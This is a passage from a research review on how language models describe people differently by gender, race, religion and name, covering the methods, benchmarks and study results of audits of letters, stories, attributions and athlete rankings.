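*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured the correlation of 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Reports that share only a name are probably less correlated, but even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the width of the interval.

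Collecting more reports per name doesn't help much. With ρ at 0.05, ten times as many reports on the same names would narrow the interval by only 13%, whereas doubling the number of names would narrow it by 29%. The correction is also less reliable when there are few names. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, names) as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

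A shared fact sheet distorts the comparison less, provided the tester pairs every name with every sheet. A sheet that stresses film study will raise mentions of decision-making in both groups, and most of that increase cancels when the tester subtracts one group's result from the other's. If the effect of the name differs from sheet to sheet, though, a result from two or three sheets may not hold for others, however many reports the tester collects.

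Researchers handle these dependencies in different ways. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers to each description of a person and treated each set as one cluster. Vohra and Ravikiran fitted a regression that gives each name and each profile its own baseline. The choice can change the conclusions. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) allowed for answers that shared a survey question or a biography, its large effects remained but several small ones for race and age did not. Miller found that the corrected standard error on one reading test was three times the naive one.

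### Turning reports into descriptors

The simplest way to code reports is with a word list. The tester lists terms such as "decision-making", "reads the field" and "poise", and a program searches for them. This method misses paraphrases and ignores context, which causes errors with phrases like "strong safety" in the football captions. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested this kind of method on agentic language (words for ambition and leadership) and communal language (words for warmth and care). Word lists classified only 47% of sentences correctly. A program that scores tone, which is usually positive for both kinds of language, classified 52% correctly. Tone scores are also biased, because the word lists behind them tend to treat "elderly" and "disabled" as negative (*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, 2025).

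Wan and Chang then trained a classifier, a program that learns the categories from labelled examples, and it reached 92%. They made the examples by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each sentence in a set of biographies in an agentic and a communal version, so that the classifier couldn't learn to associate one kind of language with one kind of person. Two people checked the labels, and the researchers dropped ambiguous sentences. The 92% therefore applies to clear-cut sentences like those in the training data, while many sentences in real references are neither agentic nor communal, or are a bit of both.

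Coding errors matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose a coder catches 80% of real mentions of decision-making and wrongly marks 10% of the other reports in both groups. If the true rates are 32% and 23%, the measured rates are 32.4% and 26.1%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 6. Now suppose both true rates are 23%, but the coder wrongly marks 15% of the other reports in one group and 10% in the other. The test would show a gap of almost 4 points, caused entirely by the coder's errors.

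The main danger in using a second language model as the judge is that it may have the same bias the tester is looking for, although it handles paraphrase much better than a word list does. *BiasScope* (2026) lists reactions to names and pronouns among possible judge biases. A label outside the text can also affect the score. In preliminary results from *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge gave the same document a lower score when its file name attributed it to a chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues compared their judge with human raters and found close agreement on gender stereotypes but weaker agreement on racial ones.

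In *With a Grain of SALT*, Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024) had a judge choose the better of two texts, such as CVs written for a man and a woman. They removed explicit mentions of the group, and a human check found traces in only 3 of 90 texts. They also showed the judge each pair in both orders. The judge's choices agreed well with the majority view of three researchers, with kappa values of 0.67 to 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The shorter text won between 55% and 77% of the time. Arif and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge didn't favour longer texts, but it would also fit a preference for shorter ones, which could skew the results if one group's CVs tended to be shorter.

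As a precaution, researchers can replace names and pronouns with placeholders before coding descriptors. They can also avoid free text by having the model choose between fixed explanations of a success, roughly as *Talent or Luck?* does.

The tester also has to decide what to count. "Slow to read defences" mentions a player's decision-making but criticizes it. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) separates the direction of a stereotype, such as whether it depicts a group as competent or incompetent, from its representativeness, which is how much of the content is about competence at all. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent, but when people list traits freely, they mostly give warm ones for nurses and competent ones for doctors.

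Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 for the characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups, then used dictionaries to code how often the answers mentioned warmth and competence (representativeness) and how favourable those mentions were (direction). Direction explained only about 5% of the variation between groups in representativeness for warmth, and 6% for competence. The overlap was larger, up to 37%, when surnames replaced group labels. Even so, Hispanic and white surnames differed by about a standard deviation in the representativeness of competence but not reliably in its direction, so an audit that measured only direction would have missed the difference. The phrases "a student of the game" and "a freak athlete" also differ mainly in representativeness, so a tester should report representativeness and direction separately.

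### What else a name signals

A name can suggest age and religion as well as race and gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, warns that the racial signal varies from name to name and is mixed up with social class. Names also differ in how common they are. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common name is often one token while a rarer one takes several. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, 44 of the 60 names split into more than one token. If the Black-associated names in a test are rarer than the white-associated ones, the model may be responding to their unfamiliarity.

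That study therefore included pairs of names matched for frequency, pairs from the same group, and invented words such as "Zephyrox" instead of names. As controls, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, changed Keisha to Aaliyah, another name associated with Black women, and separately changed the patient's gender while keeping the name Keisha. If swapping Keisha for Aaliyah alters a description as much as swapping Keisha for Emily does, race is a poor explanation of the change. Class is harder to control for. A fact sheet can state a player's age, schooling and family background, which limits what the name can suggest about them but makes the test less like ordinary use.

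Whether class counts as a confound depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know if a tool writes worse references for people called Lakisha needs to measure the effect of the whole name. Someone who claims the model is responding to race needs to separate race from class and anything else the name signals.

A name may also be too weak a signal of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave models questions from users with Black-associated names and asked them to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the list of names used, compared with 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. So a name-swap test that finds nothing may only show that the model rarely inferred race from the names. But a cue can affect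 a model's answers even without that inference. One model in the study, OLMo-2, never inferred that a user was Black from African American dialect, yet its advice changed when the dialect did.

Tonneau and colleagues also compared names with dialect, earlier conversation and explicit statements of race as cues to race, across 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. In about a third of cases, a test using only one kind of cue would have given a different result from most of the cues about which racial group the model favoured. Names were rarely the cue that gave the different result.

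### Invented people and real ones

Most name-swap tests use invented people, because a model may already associate a real person's name with facts about them. If a model calls one famous quarterback cerebral and another explosive, it may be repeating decades of slanted commentary, or it may be right about both men. Swapping their names can't settle which, since the model's training data covers both careers. The best available approach is to compare real players with similar records and adjust for position and build, which has all the difficulties of the commentary studies.

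Using invented people avoids this problem, but the model then has to make up details about them. Wan and Chang asked models for biographies of invented people, giving little more than a name, gender, race and occupation, and compared them with biographies of real people written by humans. The difference in agentic language between men and women was larger in the models' biographies. But the humans were describing actual careers, which may have differed, while the models had almost no facts. For reference letters, Wan and Chang couldn't find a large public collection written by humans, so they compared against letters that a model had written from detailed biographical information. These showed a smaller gender gap than letters written from bare prompts. This suggests that facts may leave less room for stereotypes, and that a test that gives the model few facts may overstate the bias in a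 letter based on a full CV.

A compromise is to give a real player's statistics to an invented name. This keeps the facts realistic, although a model may recognise an unusual season.

### Benchmarks of stereotyped sentences

Many published bias scores come from standard sets of test items about groups rather than descriptions of individuals. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports one item from StereoSet, "Girls tend to be more *soft/determined/fish* than boys", for which the benchmark records which word the model gives a higher probability. CrowS-Pairs compares pairs of sentences, such as one saying that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics and the same sentence about people who live in mansions. BBQ asks questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype.

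Some items in stereotype benchmarks are poor. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) had crowd workers check samples from two benchmarks, and they accepted 80% of its own items and 62% of StereoSet's. Even with better items, these benchmarks would not measure framing bias, because a model can learn to reject a crude generalisation about girls and still describe Kelly as warm and Joseph as a leader.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's scores on short bias tests predict bias in its longer writing. They ran three short tests of gender and occupation on seven models, then had the same models write bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises about people in 40 occupations. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. In the longer writing, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than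 the three expected from picking a size at random. The three writing tasks also gave inconsistent results. Seven models, all now old, are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the results don't support choosing a model by its benchmark score.

Newer models have made the mismatch between bias benchmark scores and the text models write more obvious. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Claude Opus. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and left the model to fill in the others. They then looked for attributes that appeared at least twice as often with a given group as in the stories overall, a pattern that no single story would reveal. Every model produced between 20 and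 45 associations that a panel of British participants judged harmful, such as Jewish characters working in finance.

A falling benchmark score is not good evidence of improvement either. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied ten open models on 362 English items, most of them from StereoSet and BBQ, and on translations into seven languages. For each item he computed

score = e^ℓ(s⁺) / (e^ℓ(s⁺) + e^ℓ(s⁻))

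where ℓ(s⁺) and ℓ(s⁻) are the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped version. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The English average was 0.536, and it fell in every other language for every model, reaching 0.506 in Hindi.

To find out how much of this was noise, Kumar reworded the English items without changing their meaning. Their average typically moved by 0.008, which he calls the noise floor. The drop for Spanish, 0.007, was no larger than that, but the drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili clearly were. The models still showed preferences on individual items, where their scores mostly stayed as far from 0.5 as in English but followed a different pattern. An average near 0.5 can hide strong associations in opposite directions. For example, items scoring 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, though each shows a much stronger preference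 than an item scoring 0.6.

Kumar tested small models on sentence pairs rather than descriptions of people, but a noise floor would suit name-swap tests too. The tester can reword the request for a scouting report several times without changing any facts and measure how much the gap between the groups changes. If a harmless rewording changes the gap by 6 points, a 9-point gap from a single wording is weak evidence of bias, even with 1,000 reports for each group.

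## Do language models describe comparable people differently?

Language models often describe comparable people differently, and the evidence is strongest for gender. Models tend to use more agentic language about men and more communal language about women, though the gap nearly disappeared in one experiment that combined detailed facts with an instruction not to stereotype. Results for race, religion and nationality vary much more from model to model, and some contradict the usual stereotypes.

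### Reference letters and biographies

Researchers studied gendered wording in reference letters long before language models could write them. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu et al., 2023) reviews earlier work showing that letter writers tend to describe women with words such as "delightful" and "compassionate" and men with words such as "leader" and "exceptional". Wan, Pu and colleagues add that readers generally see candidates described in agentic language as more hirable.

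Wan, Pu and colleagues gave language models male and female versions of the same biographies and asked for a letter about each person. The letters described men in more agentic terms and women in more communal ones. That result led Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) to ask in *Contaminated Collaboration* whether the bias also passes into what people write with a model's help.

The early measurements were crude, and many researchers simply searched for agentic and communal verbs. Wan and Chang point out that the classifier in the 2023 study was inaccurate on single sentences, and that the study covered only letters written by models. They built a better classifier and extended the comparison to race and to combinations of race and gender. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), they found that models' texts imply less agency for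 people who belong to more than one marginalised group, such as Black women.

Letters written by people can reveal gender even without names and pronouns. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced the names with placeholders, changed every male term to its female counterpart, and trained three models to guess each applicant's gender. The best accuracy was 68%. A program that always guessed "male" would have done slightly better, because 69% of the letters were about men. The researchers also used a score that gives both genders equal weight, and they judge the predictions to be better than chance.

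The words that pointed to women included "emotional" and "humanitarian". Removing the most predictive words and retraining the models lowered accuracy by up to 5.5%. The models only classified letters, so the study is evidence about the kind of text that language models learn from, not how they write. As with sports commentary, the wording may also reflect real differences, such as the women having done more humanitarian work.

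### Newer models

The gender difference has not gone away in newer models. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used 150 requests for persuasive messages, which GPT-4.1 had written. Each request had two versions, such as one for a message asking "my female coworker" to swap lunch shifts and one for "my male coworker". Asked to persuade a brother to learn a language, Llama 3.3 called it a game-changer for their careers, while its message to a sister mentioned spending quality time together.

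GPT-4o then compared the two messages in each pair on 19 features, including agentic and communal language, with scores from −3 to 3. A judge may favour whichever text it sees first, so the researchers had it score every pair in both orders and combined the results as

ε = ½(ε_a − ε_b)

where ε_a is the score with the message to the woman first and ε_b the score with the message to the man first. If the judge added one point to the first message every time, both scores would rise by one and the error would cancel.

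All 13 models wrote differently to women and men. Messages to women were generally more communal, affectionate and polite, and messages to men more agentic and direct. The sum of the average differences across all 19 features, ignoring their direction, was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1.

These messages addressed people rather than describing them, and a model that writes warmly to a woman may not describe her as warm in a reference. The prompts also stated the person's gender for no obvious reason, which may have led the model to treat gender as relevant. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites a study by Wölfle and Schmuck that is closer to a test of description. They found that ChatGPT's stories and ratings reproduced human gender stereotypes about warmth and competence, and sometimes exceeded them.

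### An experiment with almost no gender gap

Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between male and female names under one set of conditions. They wrote four short biographies of recent graduates, each with two agentic experiences, such as winning a hackathon, and two communal ones, such as tutoring younger students. Llama 3.3 then wrote career plans for each graduate under 100 male and 100 female names. The researchers used Wan and Chang's classifier to find the share of agentic sentences in each plan.

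The researchers instructed a neutral version of the model to consider only the person's experience, skills and interests. They instructed a biased version to believe that men are naturally driven and women naturally warm, and to recommend stereotyped jobs. In a second experiment, 123 students each wrote one career plan, either alone or with help from one of the two versions.

| Writer | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap |
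|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral instructions | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Model, biased instructions | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Students alone | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Students with biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

With 400 plans per gender, the neutral gap of 1.9 points has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 4.2 points. The true gap in this task could therefore be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. (The interval treats the plans as independent, although they all draw on the same four biographies.)

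The neutral instructions included "Do not be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs based on someone's gender," and Hossain and colleagues did not test Llama 3.3 without instructions, so this result doesn't show that the model is unbiased by default. The same model wrote differently to women and men in the study by Pauli and colleagues, but on a different task. The small gap in Hossain and colleagues' study could be due to the detailed biographies, the instruction or the task.

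The large gap under biased instructions is weak evidence of inherited bias, because the model was following those instructions. Under them, the share of agentic sentences fell by half for women but hardly changed for men.

Under the neutral instructions, the model recommended jobs held mostly by men to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. Hossain and colleagues call this a male default, and it may well be one, but it isn't a framing bias because the model treated both groups alike.

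The students' results are less certain because each group had only about 20 essays per gender, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Students who wrote alone favoured men by 11.7 points, which was barely statistically significant. Among students who used the neutral assistant, the gap was 3.2 points, and the researchers suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. But the gap was smaller mostly because the essays about men were less agentic, while those about women hardly changed.

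The biased assistant had a clearer effect, with students who used it writing much less agentic essays about women. None reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues that found no significant gender bias in a model's German writing suggestions or in the work of students who used them.

### Effort, ability, difficulty or luck

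A model can also give two people different amounts of credit when it explains why they succeeded. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 400 short statements, 20 about success and 20 about failure in each of ten areas of life, including education, the workplace and sports. They filled in names and identities to make about 140,000 prompts covering two genders, six racial groups, six religions and 15 nationalities.

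The names indicated gender, but the prompts stated the other identities outright, as in "Wei, a Chinese, won a national math competition". The study therefore mostly tests how models respond to explicit labels. The models were Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model chose between effort, ability, task difficulty and luck as explanations. (For a success, the difficulty option was that the task was easy.) The researchers used the probability p that the model gave to each option to calculate

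d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives effort 0.45, ability 0.30, difficulty 0.15 and luck 0.10, then d = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A positive score means that the model attributes the outcome mostly to the person, crediting them for a success or blaming them for a failure. According to the paper's appendix, the calculation used log-probabilities. If so, a single very unlikely option could change the sign of d.

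Raj and colleagues used three settings. In the first, the prompt described one person. In the second, it described two people who had both succeeded or both failed. In the third, an observer offered an explanation of the person's result, and the researchers varied the observer's identity. For the last two, they calculated the change from the first setting:

Δd = d_alone − d_with another person

Suppose a woman's success scores 0.50 when she appears alone and 0.30 when she appears beside a man who also succeeded. Then Δd is 0.20, which means his presence has reduced the credit she receives.

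When describing one person at a time, the models generally explained success by effort or ability and failure by circumstances. But Aya favoured difficulty and luck as explanations for both success and failure, while Qwen and Llama relied most on effort.

Raj and colleagues conclude that the models favour dominant groups and give marginalised groups less credit and more blame. Some of their results fit this. In paired prompts, Qwen tended to attribute East Asian people's successes to circumstances. In areas such as media and economics, white people received more personal credit than East Asian people for the same success.

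But many of the results don't fit this pattern. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. White and Black men both received mostly external ones. The models tended to blame French, German, Russian, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. In paired prompts, they also blamed white people more for failing. Qwen and Llama gave Sikhs and Buddhists more credit for success, while Aya blamed Christians and Jews less for failing. When two people of the same gender had the same outcome, the difference in credit between them was close to zero.

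The results with an observer are hard to reconcile. One analysis found that the observer's identity mattered more in the larger models, but another found that, for successes, it mattered most in Aya, the smallest model, and least in Llama, the largest.

The significance tests mostly do not show whether models describe comparable people differently. After correction for the number of tests, between 78% and 89% of the scores for individuals were significant, but these tests compared each group's d with zero, not with another group's d. If a model gave every group a score of 0.50, every test could be significant without any bias. Detecting bias requires testing whether two groups differ by more than they would by chance.

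The wording also introduced some noise. Raj and colleagues changed "X, a British" to "X, who is British" and checked whether Llama still picked the same explanation. Its choice changed in 1% to 20% of cases, depending on the nationality and the area of life. They regard Llama's choices as stable, and they mostly are. But a difference of a few percentage points between nationalities would be no larger than the effect of this harmless rewording.

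The sports prompts described events such as scoring the winning goal in a state championship, breaking a school's high jump record and missing most shots in a final. The models attributed sporting success mainly to internal causes, especially effort. In paired prompts, they gave both Black and white athletes relatively high internal credit. At first sight, this suggests that the models did not repeat the pattern seen in sports commentary.

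But the study could not have detected that pattern, because d adds effort and ability. Suppose a model explains a white athlete's win with probabilities of 0.6 for effort and 0.2 for ability, and a Black athlete's win with 0.2 for effort and 0.6 for ability. Both wins get a d of 0.6, even though the model described one man as hard-working and the other as gifted. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating effort from ability could reveal stereotypes that their score hides. Even then, "ability" would not distinguish mental ability from physical ability.

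Models may also explain bad behaviour differently depending on the person's gender. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) gives an example in which the same misconduct received one kind of explanation for a man and another for a woman.

### Jewish names

In Gutman and Gilead's *From Myth to Model* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions of people with Jewish names were flattering about ability but less so about warmth. The model invented 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans, one man and one woman from each group at every age from 18 to 80, and wrote a biography of about 100 words for each. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) quotes from two of the biographies. Zachary Oppenheimer, 52, is "a sharp-minded and ambitious financial analyst", while Curtis Stewart, also 52, "brings history to life with remarkable enthusiasm" and is an important source of support to others.

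The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then had models and people rate the characters. Those who originally had Jewish names were rated as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less likable. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the raters included 378 people. Their agreement with the models makes it unlikely that the difference is due only to biased AI judging. The researchers also replicated the findings with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

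However, the prompt invited stereotypes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that the model had to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at matching names to character traits, a role that calls for inferring personality from a name. The study therefore shows that the model has learned these associations, but not that it would use them in a reference for a real person named Ethan Katz with a career to describe.

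The Jewish and non-Jewish names may differ in class as well as religion, since GPT-4 Turbo generated them and its non-Jewish names included Tyler Johnson and Kyle White. Comparing the Jewish names with names that suggest wealthy, educated Protestants would help separate class from religion.

Gutman and Gilead also turned the traits that distinguished the Jewish characters into profiles and asked for famous fictional characters who matched them. The answers included Walter White from *Breaking Bad* and Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. The researchers then told three models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with those characters' traits, and all three named Jews. This last step adds little, because a question about prejudice points the model to well-known stereotypes, and the profiles already left out everything the two groups had in common.

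### Invented characters in 23 models

Le Jeune and colleagues found a related association without asking models to infer anything from a name. Each of the 23 models wrote 2,844 stories of about 200 words in each of ten languages, from prompts that gave only one attribute of the main character.

The researchers measured how strongly two attributes went together by their lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

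Here P(b | a) is the share of characters with attribute a who also have attribute b, and P(b) is the share of all characters who have b. If 10% of all characters work in finance but 24% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.4. The researchers counted only statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2.

In Le Jeune and colleagues' published table, nine of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in business, finance or law at least twice as often as characters in general. Ten models made wealthy characters Jewish at least twice as often. All 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and gave poor characters little education. Models from different companies shared many associations, and a quarter of the harmful ones appeared in at least half of the models. The researchers detected no difference between larger and smaller models. Models that users rated more highly produced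 slightly more harmful associations.

Gender stereotypes about jobs seemed rarer. Three models gave women administrative jobs at least twice as often as they gave them to characters overall. Six made administrative workers women at least twice as often as they made characters women overall, and only one gave men manual jobs at least twice as often as it gave them to characters overall. This may be a real improvement, or the threshold may miss some stereotypes, because an attribute that more than half of all characters have can't be twice as common in any group. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, so even if every administrative worker in its stories had been a woman, the share of women among them would have been only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times the overall share.

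British participants rated 118 of the 784 associations in the combined data as harmful. They judged whether an association reinforces a stereotype, not whether it is false, and some of the 118 also hold in real life, such as the link between low income and little schooling. The study also measures facts about invented characters, such as their jobs and incomes, rather than the qualities that a text praises in them. It is good evidence that models draw on group stereotypes when they invent a person, but weaker evidence about how they would describe a person whose record they are given.

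A model's harmful associations depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Most of the other studies used only English, so they would have missed many of these associations. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt tended to reduce the number of associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

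### Real public figures

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) includes a few examples about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. Gemma 3 12B completed a sentence about him for users of different backgrounds, who either stated their identity or only wrote in a particular dialect. Most completions were about the misuse of campaign funds that ended his career. For a user who wrote in Singaporean English, the model instead called him the "son of civil rights leader Reverend Jesse Jackson" and mentioned his years in Congress.

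This is framing in Entman's sense, because the model selected different facts about the same man. But the experiment varied the user rather than the person described, so it can't show whether Gemma would treat a comparable white politician differently. With one sentence per condition, chance could also explain the change. Some of the sentences are also inconsistent on basic facts, with one describing Jackson as still in prison and others as already released. Before comparing how a model frames two real careers, a researcher would have to check whether it describes both careers accurately.

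### Where the evidence is strong

The evidence is strongest for gender in open-ended writing, where the prompt supplies few facts. Studies of letters, biographies and messages used different models and coded the text differently, and most found more agentic language for men and more communal language for women. The evidence is weaker when the model has a detailed record. The best result there is a gap of about two points, but it comes from one model that was told to avoid bias.

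Tests with two quite different designs, both using invented characters, suggest that several models associate Jewish people with competence, wealth and finance. The finding that models portray Black women as having less agency is plausible but rests mainly on one benchmark, and the results of *Talent or Luck?* are too inconsistent to support a general claim about Black and white people. The evidence is also too inconsistent to support general claims about most nationalities or about religions other than Judaism.

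The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and the most detailed work on reference letters used much older ones. The stories by 23 models give good reason to expect that newer systems still stereotype the people they invent, but they are much weaker evidence of what those systems would write about two job applicants with equally good CVs.

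## Do language models repeat the commentators' pattern when they judge athletes?

No published study appears to have varied a player's race and counted the mental and physical descriptors in a language model's writing about him. The closest evidence comes from two studies. One is an audit in which models ranked athletes whose names suggested different races, and the other tested how models answer questions about Olympic events held for both men and women. Neither covers the words a model uses to praise an athlete, and both used models that are now old.

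### Ranking athletes by name

In *What's in a Name? Auditing Large Language Models for Race and Gender Bias*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and several other models for advice about a named person, and changed the name to suggest a different race or gender. The five scenarios were buying something from the person, predicting the result of a chess match or an election, ranking an athlete, and setting a new employee's salary. Most scenarios had several variants (the sports were basketball, American football, hockey and lacrosse), for a total of 14. They wrote each variant at three levels of detail, which made 42 prompts.

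Overall, the models gave less favorable advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the least favorable for names associated with Black women. Less favorable advice included a lower offer for the person's car or a lower predicted chance of winning an election. Basketball was the exception, as the models tended to give players with Black-associated names a higher estimated rank among 100 athletes.

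GPT-4o ranked Black-associated names higher in all four sports, even hockey and lacrosse, where most professionals are white. Knowledge of who plays each sport would not explain the rankings in those two, so the result better fits a general belief that Black people are athletic.

The differences between names also depended on how much detail the prompt gave. The first version of each prompt gave little besides the name, the second added a written description, and the third also gave a relevant number, such as an estimate of what a car was worth. Adding the number largely removed the differences, while the written description had inconsistent effects and sometimes made them larger. A likely reason is that a number gives the model an answer to start from, whereas the model has to turn a description into a number itself, and the name can influence that step.

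This could matter for scouting, because scouts have plenty of numbers for a player's body, such as height, weight and sprint time, but few for his judgement. If the finding carries over from rankings to descriptions, a player's name should affect what a model writes about his mind more than what it writes about his speed. This is a guess, but an experiment could check it.

### What a ranking leaves out

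A higher ranking for Black basketball players fits the stereotype that they are naturally athletic, but the stereotype also holds that white players are cleverer. A ranking can't test that second claim because it combines everything about a player into one number. A model might rank Jamal 12th because it associates his name with speed, because it associates his name with reading the game well, or because the lists of great players in its training data contain many names like his. A ranking alone would not have shown that listeners in the *White men can't jump* experiment thought the white players more intelligent.

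The basketball prompt makes this harder still, because it praised every player for both body and mind, describing him as having "physical prowess" and a "high basketball IQ". Haim and colleagues asked the model only for the ranking. The same prompt would suit a different experiment, in which the model summarises the player and the researcher checks which of the two compliments it keeps.

Their chess scenario is closer to a test of beliefs about intelligence, but it concerned other people in another game. The stereotype in sports commentary is about how people divide praise for the same athlete. The sports prompts in *Talent or Luck?* don't test this either, because that study combines effort and ability into one score.

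### Would newer models do the same?

Nobody appears to have repeated the sports scenario on current models. The audit included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2, Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B, all several generations behind today's models. Newer tests that use names come from other fields, mainly hiring, and give little reason to assume the old result still holds.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured them, and most favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points.

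This makes the older sports result harder to interpret. If a new model also ranks Black-associated names higher in basketball, it might have learned that Black players are athletic, or it might slightly favor Black-associated names whatever the question. In the 2024 audit, those names were at a disadvantage in other scenarios, which is evidence against a general preference. With a newer model, the researcher would need a comparison outside sport, preferably one unrelated to athletic ability, to tell the two explanations apart.

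Other recent results don't agree on a direction. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026 on hiring, lending and emergency triage, and found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of tests. But Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found that six locally run models preferred white-associated names when choosing between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Race had a weaker effect than gender, age or the popularity of the name, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

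A result can also go out of date even if the model keeps its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth. Preferences about universities had the same direction in all the models Facchini tested, while the hiring results suggest that preferences about race have reversed. The basketball finding could have held or reversed since 2024.

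### Men's results by default

The Olympic study is about gender and shows a model selecting between facts it has learned equally well. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) used medal results from 169 pairs of men's and women's team events held between 1988 and 2021. She asked six models who had won each event, first stating the gender ("women's rowing") and then omitting it ("rowing").

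She measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missing medallists and wrong ones. If a model names three countries and two are right, its F1 is 0.67. From this she built three measures of bias, each running from −1 (favours women) to +1 (favours men):

- The knowledge measure is the average F1 for men's events minus the average F1 for women's events, when the question states the gender.
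- The explicit measure applies when the question omits the gender but the answer mentions it. An answer scores +1 if it gives only the men's medallists, 0 if it gives both and −1 if it gives only the women's.
- The implicit measure applies when neither the question nor the answer mentions gender. It compares the answer with both sets of real results and subtracts the F1 for the women's from the F1 for the men's.

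Suppose the answer to an ambiguous question lists the three countries that won the men's medals, and one of them also won a women's medal. The answer has an F1 of 1 against the men's results and 0.33 against the women's, so its implicit score is 0.67.

| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Knowledge | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
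| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The models recalled the women's results as well as the men's. None of the six knowledge scores was statistically significant, and four leaned slightly towards women. But when the question was ambiguous, every model favoured men. The explicit score was significant for all but the two Llama models, and the implicit score for most models.

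An explicit score of 0.22 means that answers with only the men's medallists outnumbered answers with only the women's by 22 percentage points. A reader who wanted the women's results would notice they were missing and could ask again. Implicit bias is harder to spot because the answer looks complete. The implicit score is also based on fewer answers for some models. GPT-4o left the gender out on only 14% of the questions, or about 24 of 169.

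The default varied by sport. In artistic gymnastics, the average score for ambiguous questions was −0.32, in favour of women. Scores were close to zero for indoor volleyball, field hockey and handball, and were 0.36 for swimming and 0.43 for fencing. Biester notes that people see gymnastics as a feminine sport and that American television has long given women's gymnastics a large share of its coverage. She also suggests that stars such as Simone Biles and Michael Phelps may affect the answers.

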